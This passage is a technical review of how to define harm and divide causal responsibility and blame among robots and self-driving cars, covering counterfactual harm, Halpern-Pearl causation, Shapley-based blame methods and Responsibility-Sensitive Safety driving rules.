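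The default utility is meant to separate harming from failing to help. In a standard example from philosophy, Batman considers giving Robin a set of golf clubs but keeps them. Robin would have been better off with the clubs, so H2 holds. But Robin had no reason to expect them, so the default is the utility of having none, and H1 fails. If Robin were Batman's caddy and received new clubs every season, the default would be higher and keeping them would count as harm. Beckers and colleagues similarly hold that a waiter who gets no tip is harmed in the United States, where waiters expect one, but not in much of Europe.

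Their main example concerns a self-driving car that finds a stationary car ahead on a highway. A crash is 8 seconds away, but the system allows its driver, Bob, 10 seconds to take over, so the car steers into the safety fence and injures him. The injury has a utility of 0.5, hitting the stationary car 0, and no injury 1, which is also the default. If we hold fixed that the car did not hit the stationary one, staying on course would have left Bob unhurt, so steering into the fence harmed him. The harm was not strict, because staying on course would actually have led to the worse crash. Bob says he could have avoided both collisions if the car had alerted him. If the model includes an alert as a third option and Bob is right about his driving, the harm becomes strict. The definition doesn't determine which options belong in the model.

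This makes the definition hard to use as a constraint, because every available option may cause harm. Vaskov and colleagues' constraint always has a solution, because copying the default policy gives zero harm. But if Bob's car had only two options, both would cause harm, though only staying on course would cause strict harm. Strict harm can also be unavoidable. Beckers and colleagues describe an agent who can save either of two children but not both. If the survival of the child who was saved is held fixed, the other choice would have saved both, so each choice is strictly harmful. A multiplier that penalized this harm would keep rising, as in the earlier examples of unavoidable violations.

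### The dispute with the counterfactual account

Under the rival view, the counterfactual comparative account, an action harms someone if they would have been better off without it. Richens and colleagues base counterfactual harm on this account and add a default action for comparison. Beckers and colleagues object that the simple form of the account misses harm in cases of preemption, where something else would have caused the same harm anyway. They also argue that a default action can hide harm. If a doctor follows clinical guidelines and the patient has a rare, severe reaction to the drug, the doctor has harmed them. But if following the guidelines is the default, the measured harm is zero.

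Richens and colleagues reply that the default is a point of comparison, not a standard of good conduct. To find the harm done by the drug, we compare it with no treatment. To handle preemption, they use a path-specific version of counterfactual harm, which leaves out effects that pass through chosen variables. In their example, Alice steals Bob's golf clubs just before Eve would have stolen them. If we let Eve respond to Alice's action, Bob loses his clubs either way, so Alice does no harm. If we block the path from Alice's action to Eve's, Eve stays idle, as she actually did. Bob would then have kept his clubs without Alice's theft, so the harm is 1. The same calculation gives a harm of 1 for the robot and the saboteur.

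Beckers and colleagues object that Richens and colleagues give no principled way to choose the paths. Richens and colleagues answer with two stories that have the same causal structure. In one, Alice steals $1 from Bob, which prevents Eve from stealing $2. In the other, Eve is about to torture Bob to death, and Alice, who can't stop her, shoots him to spare him the pain. Many people would say Alice harmed Bob only in the first story. Since the models are the same, no formula that uses only the model and the utilities can give both answers. Richens and colleagues conclude that direct harm and total harm are different questions, and the person asking has to choose between them.

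They also give counterexamples to the rival definition. In one, a soldier is drowning, and an officer on the bank decides not to swim out. One enemy sharpshooter would have shot the soldier if the officer had attempted a rescue, and another shoots him because the officer does not. The soldier would have died whatever the officer did. But if we hold fixed that the first sharpshooter did not fire, a rescue would have succeeded, so the officer's decision counts as harm under that definition.

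Another counterexample brings back the problem of failing to help. Alice keeps her golf clubs, and Eve then robs Bob, which she wouldn't have done if he had been holding a club. For Eve's robbery to count as harm, the default utility must be higher than the utility of being robbed, but then Alice's decision to keep her clubs also counts as harm. The same would apply to a delivery robot that passed the saboteur without sounding an alarm. A default action for each agent, unlike one default utility for the whole situation, can reflect that the saboteur had a duty to leave the machine alone while the robot had no duty to guard it.

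For a training objective, this last point seems to favor Richens and colleagues' approach, because the designer usually has to set different duties for different agents. But Beckers and colleagues are right that choosing paths leaves a lot of freedom, so an evaluator should ask the designer to fix the paths before seeing the results. Otherwise, someone who wants to clear a robot of blame can usually look for a path whose removal clears it.

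### When agents react to earlier moves

Choosing which facts to hold fixed is harder over a sequence of decisions, because each decision depends on what happened before. Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2022), in *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, propose a condition called counterfactual eligibility. Under this condition, an action can be part of an actual cause only if the agent would have had the same information when choosing it in the counterfactual world.

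In the saboteur example, suppose an investigator applies the but-for test to groups of actions and looks for the smallest set of changes that would have saved the machine. The robot must keep clear at 9:00, and the saboteur must do nothing at 9:01. The saboteur did nothing at 9:01 only because the machine was already wrecked, but the group test still counts this inaction as part of the cause. Counterfactual eligibility excludes it, because the saboteur would have found an intact machine if the robot had kept clear. The inaction is then a background condition, and the robot's action is the whole cause.

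A harm can also be one that the same agent would have caused later. In an example from Triantafyllou and colleagues, an assassin poisons a victim's water and would have done so at the next opportunity if the first attempt had not taken place. A standard measure of responsibility would therefore reduce the assassin's share for the death from 1 to 1/2. The researchers change the measure so that the share stays at 1.

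A second condition is added because the Halpern-Pearl definition can count too many actions as causes. Suppose a bodyguard puts an antidote in the victim's water, and an assassin sees this and poisons the wine. If we hold the poisoned wine fixed, putting the antidote in the wine would have saved the victim, so the bodyguard's choice counts as a cause of death. But if the bodyguard had done that, the assassin would have poisoned the water. The second condition rules out the bodyguard's choice because the assassin's action counts as a cause even when the bodyguard's action is left unchanged.

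The researchers tested the definitions on a team version of the card game Goofspiel. In each round, all four players reveal a card from their hands at once, and the team with the higher total wins a prize card. The two agents followed fixed rules, while their opponents chose partly at random. For each hand size from four to eight cards, the researchers examined 50 games that the agents had failed to win and searched for the changes that would have won them.

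Playing a different card in the first round changes every later hand, so agents in the counterfactual game often choose with different information. With six cards each, the two agents made 12 choices per game. Judged by counterfactual eligibility, the Halpern-Pearl definition wrongly included two or more of these choices as parts of causes in at least half of the games, and the but-for test wrongly included three or more.

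When the researchers corrected for such violations, the largest total change in the agents' degrees of responsibility in any game was between 50% and 112%, depending on how they calculated responsibility. The total adds the changes for both agents, so it can exceed 100%. These figures show how far off a single judgment could be, not the typical error. The experiment measures disagreement with conditions that the researchers themselves proposed, and doesn't test whether other people would find the corrected judgments fairer. It also assumes that the investigator knows every agent's policy and all the hidden circumstances.

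### Choosing a test

Halpern proves that every but-for cause is also an actual cause under all three versions of the definition. An investigator can therefore start with the but-for test and stop if it shows that the harm would not have happened without the agent's action. A negative result is also enough unless there was a backup or joint cause, such as another agent that was ready to do the same damage or was doing it at the same time. In that case, the investigator needs to check further.

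During training, a designer can catch some of the remaining cases by replaying the default policy twice, once with the other agents free to respond and once with their actions fixed as recorded. The table compares the harm found by each replay with the Halpern-Pearl result, leaving out the extra minute the ticket machine would have worked.

| Case | Harm if others respond | Harm with others' recorded actions | Halpern-Pearl result |
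|---|---|---|---|
| Robot rams the machine before the saboteur can | 0 | 1 | Cause |
| Two robots ram it at once | 0 | 0 | Part of a cause |
| Car A pulls out and car B swerves into a lamp post | 1 | 0 | Cause |
| Robot slides on ice at low speed | 0 | 0 | Not a cause |

Counting the larger of the two harms handles the cases of the saboteur and the swerving driver. The case of the two robots needs a third replay in which both keep clear. Counting the larger harm also penalizes a robot that bruises a pedestrian while pushing her out of the way of a car, because she would have been unhurt without the push if the car's miss is held fixed. To avoid this, the designer would have to exempt actions that prevent something worse, much as H3 does.

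The full definition requires searching over sets of facts to hold fixed. With 10 other variables there are 1,024 possible sets, and with 30 more than a billion. Aleksandrowicz, Chockler and Halpern (2014), in *The Computational Complexity of Structure-Based Causality*, show that the 2005 revision made the problem harder. The modified version is easier but still intractable in general, and deciding whether there was harm is at least as hard. Beckers and colleagues expect this to matter little in practice because models of harm will have few variables. Richens and colleagues disagree, pointing out that even their simple drug model has a continuous range of doses and outcomes.

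Kerkhove, Alechina and Dastani (2025) prove in *Causes and Strategies in Multiagent Systems* that, in deterministic models without feedback loops, a group's actions are a but-for cause exactly when the group had a strategy that would have avoided the outcome while everyone else behaved as the model predicts. This makes but-for causes easier to find than other actual causes, because an investigator can look for such a strategy directly. To find the others, the investigator generally has to know already which facts to hold fixed.

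Sampling can reduce the computation required. In *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation*, Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues (2026) use random samples to estimate an average over many sets of fixed facts, rather than searching for one set that reveals a cause. Their scores agreed with the Halpern-Pearl results in all ten checks on small models, including cases of preemption and overdetermination. The method also worked on models too large for an exact search to finish within an hour on inexpensive hardware. But it can miss a cause that only a few rare sets reveal, and in the worst case finding one takes as much computation as the exact search.

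Sampling still requires a full causal model. In the ticket machine example, that model must include who struck the final blow. A simulator can easily record this, but a street camera may have missed it.

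## Dividing responsibility among several agents and chance

When two robots ram the ticket machine at the same moment, each robot's action is part of the cause, but this doesn't tell the designer how much of the damage to count against each one. Chockler and Halpern define an agent's degree of responsibility for an outcome as

1/(k + 1),

where k is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome would depend on what the agent did. An agent whose action is not a cause has a degree of 0.

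In the earlier example of a 6–5 election, every winning vote is decisive, so k is 0 and each winning voter has a degree of responsibility of 1. In the 11–0 election, five other people would have to switch before a single vote could decide the result, so each voter has a degree of 1/6. In a 1001–0 election, the degree would be 1/501.

The degree relies on the original version of the Halpern-Pearl definition, which, unlike the modified version, lets us imagine that other agents acted differently. If two robots ram the ticket machine together, the damage depends on one of them only if the other keeps clear, so k is 1 and each has a degree of 1/2. A robot that wrecks the machine a minute before the saboteur arrives also has a degree of 1/2, while the saboteur has 0. If a designer multiplied the robot's penalty by its degree, half the damage would go unpenalized, although the robot did all of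 it.

The degrees are therefore not shares of a total, since they add up to 6 in the 6–5 vote and to 11/6 in the 11–0 vote. They also don't measure the size of each contribution, which Halpern illustrates with two voters who control different numbers of votes. Suppose two robots push on a barrier that gives way at a force of 10, one with a force of 9 and the other with a force of 1. Each has a degree of 1 because the barrier would have held if either robot had not pushed.

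The degree can also assign responsibility to bystanders. In an example Halpern discusses, a doctor forgets to treat a patient, and 99 other doctors in the hospital could have done so. If the model includes all 100, each doctor's failure to act is a cause with a degree of 1, since treatment by any of them would have been enough. Halpern solves this by leaving the other doctors out of the model or using a more refined definition of cause. A designer with a large fleet of robots would have to make the same choice for every robot that drove past an accident it could have prevented.

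### Two cars at a snowy junction

Mu and Najib divide responsibility with the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a total among the members of a group. In their example, two self-driving cars approach a junction in the snow, neither brakes, and they crash. If they had braked, car 1 would have failed to stop with probability 0.2 and car 2 with probability 0.6. Either car stopping would have prevented the crash.

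For each set of cars J, let v(J) be the probability of a crash if the cars in J behave as they did and the others do their best to prevent it:

- v(both) = 1, because neither car brakes.
- v(car 1) = 0.6, because only car 2 brakes, and it fails to stop with probability 0.6.
- v(car 2) = 0.2, because only car 1 brakes, and it fails to stop with probability 0.2.
- v(neither) = 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12, because both cars brake and the crash happens only if both fail to stop.

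Now imagine starting from the case where both cars brake and adding their actual behavior one car at a time. The Shapley value of a car is the average increase it brings over all possible orders. With n agents, the formula for agent i is

φᵢ = Σ_J [|J|! (n − |J| − 1)! / n!] · [v(J ∪ {i}) − v(J)],

where the sum covers every set J that leaves out i. With two cars there are only two orders. Car 1 adds 0.6 − 0.12 = 0.48 if it comes first and 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 if it comes second, for an average of 0.64. Car 2 adds 0.2 − 0.12 = 0.08 or 1 − 0.6 = 0.4, for an average of 0.24.

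The shares add up to 0.88. The remaining 0.12 is the probability that the cars would have crashed even if both had braked, so it belongs to the ice. We can see where all three numbers come from by listing what could have happened if the cars had braked:

| If both cars had braked | Probability | Car 1's share | Car 2's share | Ice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only car 1 would have stopped | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0 | 0 |
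| Only car 2 would have stopped | 0.08 | 0 | 0.08 | 0 |
| Both would have stopped | 0.32 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0 |
| Neither would have stopped | 0.12 | 0 | 0 | 0.12 |
| Total | 1 | 0.64 | 0.24 | 0.12 |

Car 1 bears more responsibility because it was more often the only car that could have prevented the crash. If both cars had braked and crashed anyway, both shares would be zero.

The ice also affects how the remaining responsibility is split between the cars. On a dry road, where both cars could certainly have stopped, each car's share would be 0.5. The ice therefore lowers car 2's share by 0.26 but raises car 1's by 0.14, because car 1 can rely less on car 2 to stop.

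Mu and Najib consider it reasonable to expect more from the more capable agent, and they are probably right about a driver who chooses not to brake. But this expectation also means that worse brakes lower a car's share of responsibility. If car 2 had no working brakes at all, its share would be 0, car 1's would be 0.8, and the ice would account for 0.2. The robot that drives into an icy alley too fast to stop raises the same problem. The model starts at the junction, so it leaves out the owner's earlier decision to send out a car that couldn't stop. To count that decision, the designer has to include it in the model as one of the choices.

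### When responsibility affects what agents choose

Mu and Najib also consider agents that care about their own responsibility. Each car maximizes its expected payoff minus λ times its Shapley share. Mu and Najib look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no agent can gain by changing only its own strategy.

In Mu and Najib's example, car 1 gets a payoff of 3 if it brakes and 2 if it doesn't, while car 2 gets 1 if it brakes and 3 if it doesn't. A crash subtracts another 3 from car 1's payoff and another 1 from car 2's, and λ is 10. In the published solution, car 1 brakes with probability 0.42 and car 2 with probability 0.625. However, the solution uses values of v that contradict their own definition.

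With the correct values, car 1 always brakes, because braking gives it a higher payoff and makes a crash less likely. Car 2 then gains 2 by not braking, while the probability of a crash rises only from 0.12 to 0.2. This raises its expected damage by 0.08, and its share of responsibility is also 0.08. Car 2 therefore brakes only if 0.08λ is greater than 2 − 0.08 = 1.92, so λ must be above 24. With λ at 10, it never brakes.

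A designer could raise λ to 25, but this might not be an improvement. If the payoffs include everything that matters, car 2 would be overcautious, giving up a payoff of 2 to save both cars a total of 0.08 × 4 = 0.32 in expected damage. Penalizing an agent for its share of responsibility leads to good choices only if the penalty matches the harm.

### Five ways to divide blame

*On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2021) compares the Shapley value with four other ways of dividing blame. In the paper's model, the agents share one reward and are blamed for falling short of the best result they could have achieved together. For any group S, Δ_S is how much the group could have improved the result by changing its own policies while everyone else kept theirs. It shows whether the group had a better strategy available,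 much as Kerkhove and colleagues' test for but-for causes does.

If a crash at the snowy junction counts as a loss of 1, Δ is 0.8 for car 1, 0.4 for car 2 and 0.88 for both together. The five methods use these numbers differently:

- Marginal contribution blames each agent for what it could have improved alone.
- The Shapley value averages the improvement an agent adds over all orders of joining. At the junction it gives the same shares as before.
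- The Banzhaf index averages the improvement an agent adds over all the groups it could join, with equal weight for each group.
- Max-efficient rationality assigns as much blame as it can without blaming any group for more than that group could have improved.
- Average participation, the researchers' own method, divides each group's Δ equally among those members who can make a difference in at least one group. It then averages the results over all groups.

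Triantafyllou and colleagues judge the methods by several properties, including these:

- Validity: the total blame is never more than the total avoidable loss.
- Efficiency: the total blame is exactly equal to the avoidable loss.
- Rationality: no group receives more blame than the improvement it could have made by itself.
- Performance monotonicity: if an agent switches to a policy that gives an equal or better result, and the others keep theirs, its blame doesn't rise.

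To help show how the methods differ, consider a second example in which three robots stand by while a heavy load rolls down a ramp and hits a wall, causing a loss of 1. Any two of them could have held the load, but one alone could not. The table lists the blame each method assigns in both examples and the properties each method has in general.

| Method | Junction: car 1, car 2 | Ramp: each robot | Valid | Efficient | Rational | Performance-monotonic |
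|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal contribution | 0.80, 0.40 | 0 | No | No | No | Yes |
| Shapley value | 0.64, 0.24 | 0.33 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Banzhaf index | 0.64, 0.24 | 0.50 | No | No | No | No |
| Max-efficient rationality | 0.88 in total | 0 | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Average participation | 0.41, 0.28 | 0.19 | Yes | Weaker form | No | Weaker form |

Marginal contribution assigns a total of 1.2 at the junction, more than the 0.88 that the cars could have avoided, because it counts twice the cases where both cars could have stopped. On the ramp it assigns nothing, since no robot could have held the load alone. The Banzhaf index assigns too much on the ramp, a total of 1.5 for a loss of 1. Max-efficient rationality does not always determine a single division. At the junction, it accepts any split of the 0.88 that gives car 1 at most 0.8 and car 2 at most 0.4, so someone has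 to choose a tie-breaking rule.

Triantafyllou and colleagues found the same pattern in a simulation with four agents that had to coordinate their moves. When any one agent could have fixed the problem, marginal contribution assigned too much blame. When at least two had to change, marginal contribution and max-efficient rationality assigned no blame, and the Banzhaf index assigned too much. Average participation never assigned too much, but it assigned less in total as the task required more coordination. The Shapley value always assigned the full amount.

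### Behaving better and receiving more blame

The Shapley value can penalize an improvement. Triantafyllou and colleagues show this with a small abstract game, which we can picture as two robots facing a pallet that blocks a corridor. Each can wait, nudge the pallet or lift it. If both wait, the corridor stays blocked and the reward is 0. If at least one lifts and neither nudges, the corridor is clear and the reward is 2. If either nudges, the pallet jams halfway and the reward is 0.9.

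Suppose both robots wait. Either could have raised the reward to 2 by lifting, so they share the blame equally and each receives 1. Now suppose robot 1 nudges the pallet while robot 2 still waits. The reward rises to 0.9, and the avoidable loss falls to 1.1. But robot 2 can no longer raise the reward by acting differently, so robot 1 receives all the blame, and its share rises from 1 to 1.1 even though it improved the result.

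Any other method that divides the whole loss has the same problem if it meets two modest conditions: agents in the same position receive equal blame, and agents who can't make a difference receive none. These conditions fix the blame at 1 before the nudge and 1.1 after it. Triantafyllou and colleagues conclude that no method can meet both conditions and also be efficient and performance-monotonic.

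Marginal contribution does not satisfy efficiency. Under this method, Robot 1's blame falls from 2 to 1.1, and the drop of 0.9 equals the gain in reward. Under average participation, its blame falls from 1 to about 0.73, although that method guarantees a drop only when the change leaves the same agents able to make a difference, which isn't the case here.

The problem also appeared in a simulation where one agent steered a figure across a grid and a second agent could override its moves for a small penalty. The researchers varied the accuracy of the second agent's model of the first. The team did best when this model was accurate. The second agent also received the least blame in that case under marginal contribution and average participation, but not under the Shapley value or the Banzhaf index. An agent that wanted to lower its Shapley blame would therefore have had a reason to act on an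 inaccurate model of its partner.

### Blame when the policies are uncertain

All five methods require each agent's policy as an input. An investigator usually has to estimate the policies from records, and a wrong estimate can lead them to blame an agent for something it didn't do. Triantafyllou and colleagues therefore propose Blackstone consistency, which requires that uncertainty about the policies never increase any agent's blame. They named it after the English jurist William Blackstone, who thought it better to let ten guilty people escape than to make one innocent person suffer.

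They compare three ways to calculate the Shapley value from uncertain estimates:

1. Use the single best estimate of the policies as if it were correct.
2. Among all the policies that fit the records, use the joint policy with the best overall result. This keeps the total blame from being too high, though one agent may still receive too much.
3. For each agent separately, use the lowest blame that any policy consistent with the records would give it. This method is Blackstone-consistent.

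In the simulations, the single best estimate usually gave an agent too much blame, and the excess grew with the uncertainty. The Blackstone-consistent version never gave an agent too much blame, but it assigned less total blame as the uncertainty grew. It was also slower, taking about 92 seconds on a laptop with four agents, compared with about 2 seconds for the single estimate.

The researchers also made the other methods Blackstone-consistent. Adding uncertainty changed average participation the least, though the Shapley value still assigned more blame in total. Marginal contribution and max-efficient rationality assigned no blame even when the uncertainty was small, so they would be of little use to an investigator with incomplete records.

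Assigning agents too little blame gives them less reason to behave well. If they know that poor records lower their blame, they also have a reason to keep poor records. A designer who controls the agents can avoid much of this problem by logging their policies, and then has to estimate only outsiders' behavior.

### Counting the options that an agent takes away

All the methods so far divide responsibility for a result. George, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2025) instead measure how much one agent narrows another's choices, in *Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions*. Their measure applies to people, robots and vehicles that share a space.

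The calculation considers a short period in which each agent accelerates at a constant rate in some direction. An action is feasible for agent j if it doesn't lead to a collision, given what everyone else is doing. Let V_j be the size of j's feasible set when agent i does what it actually did, and let V_j* be its size when i does what people would normally expect, such as keeping its speed and direction. The responsibility of i toward j is then

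(V_j* − V_j) / V_j*,

with values limited to the range from −1 to 1. (A tiny constant in the denominator prevents division by zero.) The expected action serves as a baseline, so an agent that does what people expect has a score of 0.

For example, a robot cuts across a pedestrian's path, and the pedestrian slows down to make room. The robot's maneuver removes 30% of the pedestrian's feasible actions, so its score toward her is 0.3. By slowing down, she increases the robot's feasible actions by 10%, so her score toward the robot is −0.1. George and colleagues call a positive score assertive and a negative one courteous.

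The score can be positive even in a near miss. In another of their examples, one agent approaches a second from behind while a third cuts across in front. Depending on how the middle agent accelerates, it collides with the one behind, collides with the one in front or gets through. The other two agents' scores toward it are 0.2 and 0.1 in all three cases, because these scores don't depend on what the middle agent does. A method that divides the harm from a collision would assign the other two no share if the middle agent got through, although they took the same risk with its safety. CARGO's responsibility score, described in an earlier section, can also be positive without a crash, but it depends on learned predictions of risk.

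The measure also depends on the situation and does not treat speed as bad in itself. When two agents are about to cross paths, one that speeds up may clear the way sooner. In one such case, speeding up scores −0.2 and slowing down scores 0.1.

An agent can use the scores to choose its next action if it can predict what others will do. To choose, it has to combine its scores toward everyone nearby. Minimizing the highest score protects the person whose options shrink most. George and colleagues show that this can lead to a very different action from minimizing the average score.

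The measure has several weaknesses:

- It misses joint causes. If two agents rush at a stationary third from opposite sides, the one in the middle has no feasible action left, yet both attackers score 0, because either one alone would have been enough. George and colleagues suggest measures of group responsibility for such cases.
- It looks at one short period and ignores how the agents got there, so a robot already sliding down the icy alley would have no responsibility for having entered it.
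- It counts every feasible action equally. An agent that blocks ten escape routes nobody would use scores higher than one that blocks the only route a pedestrian is likely to take.

George and colleagues evaluate the scores only by comparing them with intuition in constructed cases. They didn't test whether high scores predict real collisions or match other people's judgments. They also consider the present version too slow to guide a vehicle in real time.

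### Choosing a method for training or for explanation

For training, marginal contribution seems the best starting point. It defines an agent's blame as the best result the agent could have achieved, given what the others did, minus the actual result. The best achievable result doesn't depend on what the agent did, so if the others' policies stay the same, the agent can lower its blame only by improving the actual result. This measure also excludes harm the agent couldn't have prevented, which avoids the runaway multiplier.

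The blame can add up to more than the loss, but training penalties, unlike liability payments, don't have to balance. A greater concern is that the other agents may also be learning. An agent could then lower its blame by leading them into behavior that leaves it unable to help. (A later section discusses this kind of blame shifting.)

Marginal contribution also gives no guidance when agents can prevent harm only together. On the ramp, a robot that tries to hold the load alone doesn't change the result, so its blame is zero whether it tries or not. The Shapley value does reward the attempt, because if one robot holds the load while the others stand by, its share falls from 1/3 to 0 and each of the others' shares rises to 1/2. A designer might therefore prefer Shapley shares for tasks that require such coordination, after checking for situations like the jammed pallet. This argument rests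 on small examples, since Triantafyllou and colleagues measured the blame for given policies and didn't train agents to reduce it.

The Shapley value is usually better for explaining a violation afterward, because it accounts for all the avoidable harm and shows separately how much was unavoidable. It doesn't reward every improvement, but that matters less if nobody will train on the result. The calculation grows quickly with the number of agents, since 20 agents can form about a million groups. If the explanation could lead to a punishment, an investigator should also give the Blackstone-consistent figure, to show how much of an agent's share depends on uncertain estimates. George and colleagues' measure is more useful for finding cases to investigate, including near misses. They suggest using high scores to flag interactions in large traffic datasets for expert review.

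None of these methods accounts for whether an agent broke a rule. Triantafyllou and colleagues describe two drivers who collide at an intersection while driving below the speed limit. One ran a stop sign but could have done nothing else to avoid the crash. The other obeyed the law but would probably have avoided the crash by speeding. A method based only on results assigns more blame to the driver who obeyed the law.

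## Setting rules of conduct instead of measuring causes

The methods so far start from a harm, or a prediction of one, and work out which agents made a difference to it. A designer can instead set rules in advance for how agents must treat each other, and hold responsible whoever breaks one. In the collision at the intersection, the driver who ran the stop sign would be responsible. Negligence law works in a similar way, and its drawback is that it gives careful agents no reason to make fewer trips.

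Tort law, which governs compensation for injuries, requires "reasonable care" toward others but doesn't specify how many meters a driver should keep from the car ahead. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) translates this duty into formulas. The three worked at Mobileye, a self-driving technology company, and named their model Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS).

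"On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars" starts from the fact that no car can guarantee that it will never be in a collision. A car in the middle lane of a highway, with other cars on every side, can't escape if one of them swerves into it, and the only way to avoid such positions is to stay in the parking lot. The paper's goal is a car that never causes an accident and can make up for reasonable mistakes by others. The paper also gives reasons to doubt that test miles can establish safety. Human driving leads to about one death per million hours, so showing that a car is a thousand times safer would take some 30 billion miles, and any change to the software would restart the count.

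They want the rules to match how people understand the duty of care, and to prevent all accidents if everyone follows them. The rules should also allow normal driving, and engineers should be able to prove that a car obeys them. In words, the rules are:

1. Do not hit the car in front.
2. Leave enough room when moving in front of another car.
3. Wait for others to yield the right of way instead of forcing them to.
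4. Take extra care where something blocks the view.
5. Avoid an accident if you can do so without causing another.

### The safe distance and the proper response

The first rule becomes a minimum gap. Suppose the car in front suddenly brakes as hard as the model allows. The car behind takes a time ρ to respond and may still be accelerating until then. The gap is safe if the car behind can nevertheless stop in time:

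d = max(0, v_r ρ + ½ a ρ² + (v_r + aρ)² / (2b_min) − v_f² / (2b_max)).

Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, a is the rear car's greatest acceleration during the response time, b_min is the least braking it must then apply, and b_max is the hardest braking it has to expect from the front car.

Two cars are traveling at 20 meters per second. The follower accelerates at 2 m/s² during its 1-second response time, then brakes at 4 m/s², while the leader brakes at 8 m/s². The follower covers 20 + 1 = 21 meters before it brakes and reaches 22 meters per second, so it needs another 22²/8 = 60.5 meters to stop. The leader stops within 20²/16 = 25 meters, so the safe distance is 21 + 60.5 − 25 = 56.5 meters.

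A similar formula gives a safe sideways distance. Two cars can collide only if both distances are too short, and RSS calls such a situation dangerous. Each car must then make a proper response, which depends on which distance became unsafe last. If the follower has come too close from behind, it must brake at b_min or harder after the response time, until the gap is safe again. The leader must not brake harder than b_max. If a car drifts over from the next lane, the sideways distance became unsafe last, so that car must stop drifting, while a car keeping to its lane has nothing to correct.

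The fifth rule adds a duty to make up for other people's mistakes. If the other car isn't responding properly, the car must still avoid the collision if it can do so without breaking its duties to anyone else. The harm constraint with a braking default had no such duty. If a pedestrian steps out improperly and the robot has room to steer around her, RSS requires it to steer.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that no collisions happen if everyone complies with RSS. Two cars that start at a safe distance can't collide while that distance remains safe. When the distance first becomes unsafe, it is by definition still long enough for the proper response to work. The cars therefore either return to a safe distance or stop moving toward each other, and the same argument applies again. A car can work out its duties to each neighbor separately and then obey the strictest limit. So if two cars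 collide in full view of each other, at least one of them broke a rule, and RSS holds that car responsible.

*Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (Hasuo, 2022) compares the rules to contracts. Each agent may assume that the others follow them and must guarantee that it does too. A designer could put such a contract into a training constraint by counting every moment of improper conduct by the agent instead of every collision. A collision caused only by the cyclist's conduct would then not count against the agent, and nobody would have to replay the run under another policy. The multiplier also wouldn't grow without bound, provided that the agent can always respond properly.

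### How much caution to require

The assumed braking values determine how cautiously the cars must drive. The table varies the values in the example above one at a time. The last column gives the maximum number of cars that one lane can carry per hour if each car is 4.5 meters long and keeps exactly the safe distance.

| Assumption | Safe distance (m) | Cars per hour |
|---|---|---|
| As in the example | 56.5 | 1,180 |
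| Leader could stop instantly | 81.5 | 840 |
| Leader brakes at 6 m/s² at most | 48.2 | 1,370 |
| Follower brakes at 6 m/s² at least | 36.3 | 1,760 |
| Response time of 0.3 seconds | 34.1 | 1,860 |

The last row matches sample values that Hasuo quotes. Assuming that the leader can brake harder makes a real car less likely to brake harder than assumed, but it also lengthens every gap. At the extreme, a car would have to treat everything ahead as stationary, which Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say would prevent normal traffic flow. They want regulators to set the values, with different ones for robots and humans and for dry, wet and icy roads.

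The values also determine who is responsible. Suppose the leader brakes at 10 m/s² to avoid a child, and the follower, a loaded truck at exactly the safe distance, can't brake harder than 4 m/s² or steer clear. In the worst case, the truck hits the leader at about 6 m/s. The leader is responsible for the collision because it broke the rules by braking harder than the 8 m/s² limit. If a regulator sets this limit too low, an emergency stop counts as improper conduct.

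Hidden ice causes the opposite problem. A following car that tries to brake but slides does not reach the required deceleration of 4 m/s², so on a literal reading of the rule it is responsible, even though it had no better action available. A separate value for icy roads helps only if the car has information about the ice. The counterfactual methods handled Tuesday's collision better because they were based on what the robot could have changed.

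*VLM-CASE* (2026), one of several attempts to avoid fixed values, cites calibration studies in which values that matched average human driving could be too lax for bad conditions and too strict for ordinary ones. It also cites a 2019 argument by Koopman and colleagues that braking ability and road friction vary so much that any values chosen at the design stage will be either unsafe or overly cautious.

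### Collisions in which the car did nothing improper

*Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (Corso, Du and colleagues, 2019) trained a program to find likely ways for a simulated car to hit a pedestrian at a crosswalk. The program controlled the pedestrian's movements and the noise in the car's sensors. In most of the collisions it found, the car was not at fault under the RSS rules. In one, the car braked hard, the pedestrian ran into its front corner, and all the car's actions were proper.

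The proof requires both parties to comply, and the researchers classified only the car's conduct, so this doesn't refute it. They also used only the basic distance rules and left out the duty to take evasive action, so the car might have been able to do more.

They then rewarded the program only for collisions in which the car had acted improperly. Every collision it found now included improper conduct, in most cases for more than a quarter of the run. In one, sensor noise kept the car from stopping for a pedestrian directly ahead. This is an easy way for an evaluator looking for faults in the car to set aside the collisions that others caused.

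The proof also barely covers chance events. *Vision Zero* (2019), a follow-up on RSS, notes that hardware failures, sensing errors, software bugs or an "act of god" can still cause accidents. Hasuo gives the example of a comet that suddenly stops the leading car, and treats it as outside the rule's scope.

### Hidden cars and hidden children

Suppose a car is following a van on a highway, and the van hides a stationary vehicle ahead. The van swerves around the vehicle at the last moment, and the car can't avoid hitting it. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues conclude that nobody is clearly responsible. The car was entitled to assume that the van was keeping a safe distance from whatever was in front of it. The van broke that rule, but since it wasn't in the collision, "it is not clear if we can blame it".

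They considered making the follower allow for a hidden stationary vehicle. At 30 meters per second, with braking of 10 m/s², it would have to stay 45 meters behind the van, and they point out that highway drivers commonly keep a much shorter distance. They respond with a second proof that no collisions happen, even with hidden areas, if everyone complies with the rules. The van did not comply, so the collision does not contradict the proof. But the proof implies only that somebody broke a rule, and that may not have been one of the colliding cars.

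The but-for test does better here. If the van had kept its distance and braked, the car behind would have stopped too, so the van's conduct was a cause of the collision. A designer who trains the van can get the same result with a rule that penalizes the unsafe distance, whether or not the van is in the collision that follows.

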